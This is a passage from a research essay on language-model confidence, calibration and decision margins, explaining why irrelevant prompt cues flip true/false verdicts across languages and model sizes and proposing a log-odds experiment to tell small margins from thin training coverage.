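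Knowledge from training appears to be one source of this confidence. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that a model's susceptibility to context was related to how familiar the subject was likely to be from the training data. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), more than 95% of the questions that a model answered with a confidence score of at least 0.95 were ones whose answers it had learned well.

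In all these experiments, the context contained relevant information, although it was sometimes wrong. A document that states a different dose gives the model a reason to change its answer, but a description of an investor does not. If a model knows an answer firmly, an irrelevant cue should be no more likely to change it than relevant information, but these studies did not test that.

### Confidence is not the same as margin

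Small models often sound more certain, which may seem to contradict this account. Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages and counted how often each gave a definite True or False verdict. Llama-2 7B did so for up to 88% of the claims, depending on the prompt, but only around 60% of its definite verdicts were right. Up to 89% of GPT-4o's definite verdicts were right, but with some prompts it gave them for fewer than 40% of the claims. Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

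However, the researchers measured willingness to answer, not the margin between the probabilities of True and False. A model that gives True a probability of 51% and False 49% can still answer "True" without qualification, and that verdict would count as definite even though a small change in those probabilities could reverse it. The researchers also classed any answer containing "probably" or "possibly" as indefinite, so a model that often hedges would seem unsure even if its probabilities were extreme. GPT-4o's refusals in the study by Saju and colleagues could be misread in the same way. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not describe current ones.

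Studies that use answer probabilities mostly examine calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. A model that is confidently wrong has a large margin, so a cue will seldom change its verdict. An underconfident model may be right, but a cue can easily change its verdict because its margin is small.

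Both errors occur outside English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models trained to give a probability for each possible decision. Across 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. If an application accepted only answers above a confidence level chosen for 95% accuracy in English, the answers it accepted in Tamil would be 90% accurate. Accuracy can evidently fall without a matching fall in margins. All the models had between 26 and 57 billion parameters, so the study cannot show how small models compare with large ones.

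Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same test questions, and models scored higher on those translated by a language model in all 23 comparisons. The financial benchmark's claims in Chinese, Greek and Bengali were also machine-translated. Although native speakers corrected them, the benchmark's accuracy figures in these languages may be higher than they would be for claims that people had originally written in them.

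Among smaller models, Llama 3 was underconfident outside English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of 7B to 14B models on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages, had errors of 12.1% and 13.7%. If Llama 3.3 70B is underconfident in the same way, smaller margins could add to its strong reactions in Chinese. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. So the effect of language on margins depends on how a developer trained the model, even at similar sizes.

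Good calibration does not guarantee large margins either. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, estimated whether a claim is true without asking for a verdict. They measured how probable its exact wording was after an introduction describing a true statement, and again after one describing a false statement. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the evidence for the claim:

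$$E = \ln P(\text{claim}\mid\text{"true" introduction}) - \ln P(\text{claim}\mid\text{"false" introduction})$$

In Hindi, the calibration error of the resulting probabilities was 6%, compared with 16% in English. But a randomly chosen true claim scored higher than a randomly chosen false one only 58% of the time in Hindi, compared with 78% in English and the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the Hindi probabilities were probably close to 50%, which would explain the low calibration error but also make verdicts based on them easy to flip.

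### Telling small margins from thin coverage

The two explanations can both be right. If a model rarely saw a fact in training, it may score the claim near zero, and a cue can then reverse the verdict. In that case, thin coverage causes the deviation by leaving a small margin. Supplying the missing fact should make the verdict steadier under either explanation, so an experiment with added evidence would not distinguish between them.

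The threshold and coverage accounts make different predictions for two kinds of claim. Some claims concern well-known facts but are hard to call, for example because they exaggerate something that really happened. A model can have learned everything relevant to such a claim and still have a small margin, so the threshold account predicts flips where the coverage account does not. Other claims are obscure, but the model labels them False by default, with a large margin. These verdicts should flip often if rare facts make a model rely on the cue, but hardly at all if only the margin matters. Qwen3-8B's many False verdicts on true claims could be of this kind, but checking this would require its probabilities.

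The measurement that could decide between the explanations is the log-odds of True over False for each claim:

$$m = \ln\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{False})}$$

Researchers could use it as follows, with small and large models from the same family:

1. Record $m$ for every claim with no description, with a meaningless description, and with each investor. All the prompts should contain the same instructions.
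2. Word the baseline prompt in two ways, and use one wording to group the claims by margin and the other to measure the push. If the same result serves both purposes, claims that scored unusually high by chance will appear to move back towards zero when the cue is added.
3. Fit the line $m_c = a\,m_0 + b$ for each model. This shows whether the cue mainly shrinks the margins or pushes them in one direction.
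4. Compare the flip rates of small and large models on claims with the same margin. If the gap disappears, margins explain it. If it remains, the cue affects the small model more strongly.
5. Move each model's threshold until all the models answer True equally often at baseline, then count the flips again. This requires only arithmetic on the recorded values, and it shows how much of the gap comes from leaning towards False.
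6. Compare rare and common facts at equal margins. If claims about rare facts still flip more often, thin coverage must also make the cue more powerful.

The evidence score from Srey and colleagues would add a useful check because it does not depend on the words True and False. If a small model's score separates true from false claims well but the model still answers False to most claims, it contains the relevant information and its threshold is in the wrong place. If the score separates the claims no better than the verdicts do, moving the threshold will not help much.

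For closed models that do not reveal these probabilities, asking for a confidence rating is a poor substitute. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised models' stated confidence and weakened its link with their internal probabilities. A cue could therefore change the rating without moving the claim closer to the threshold.
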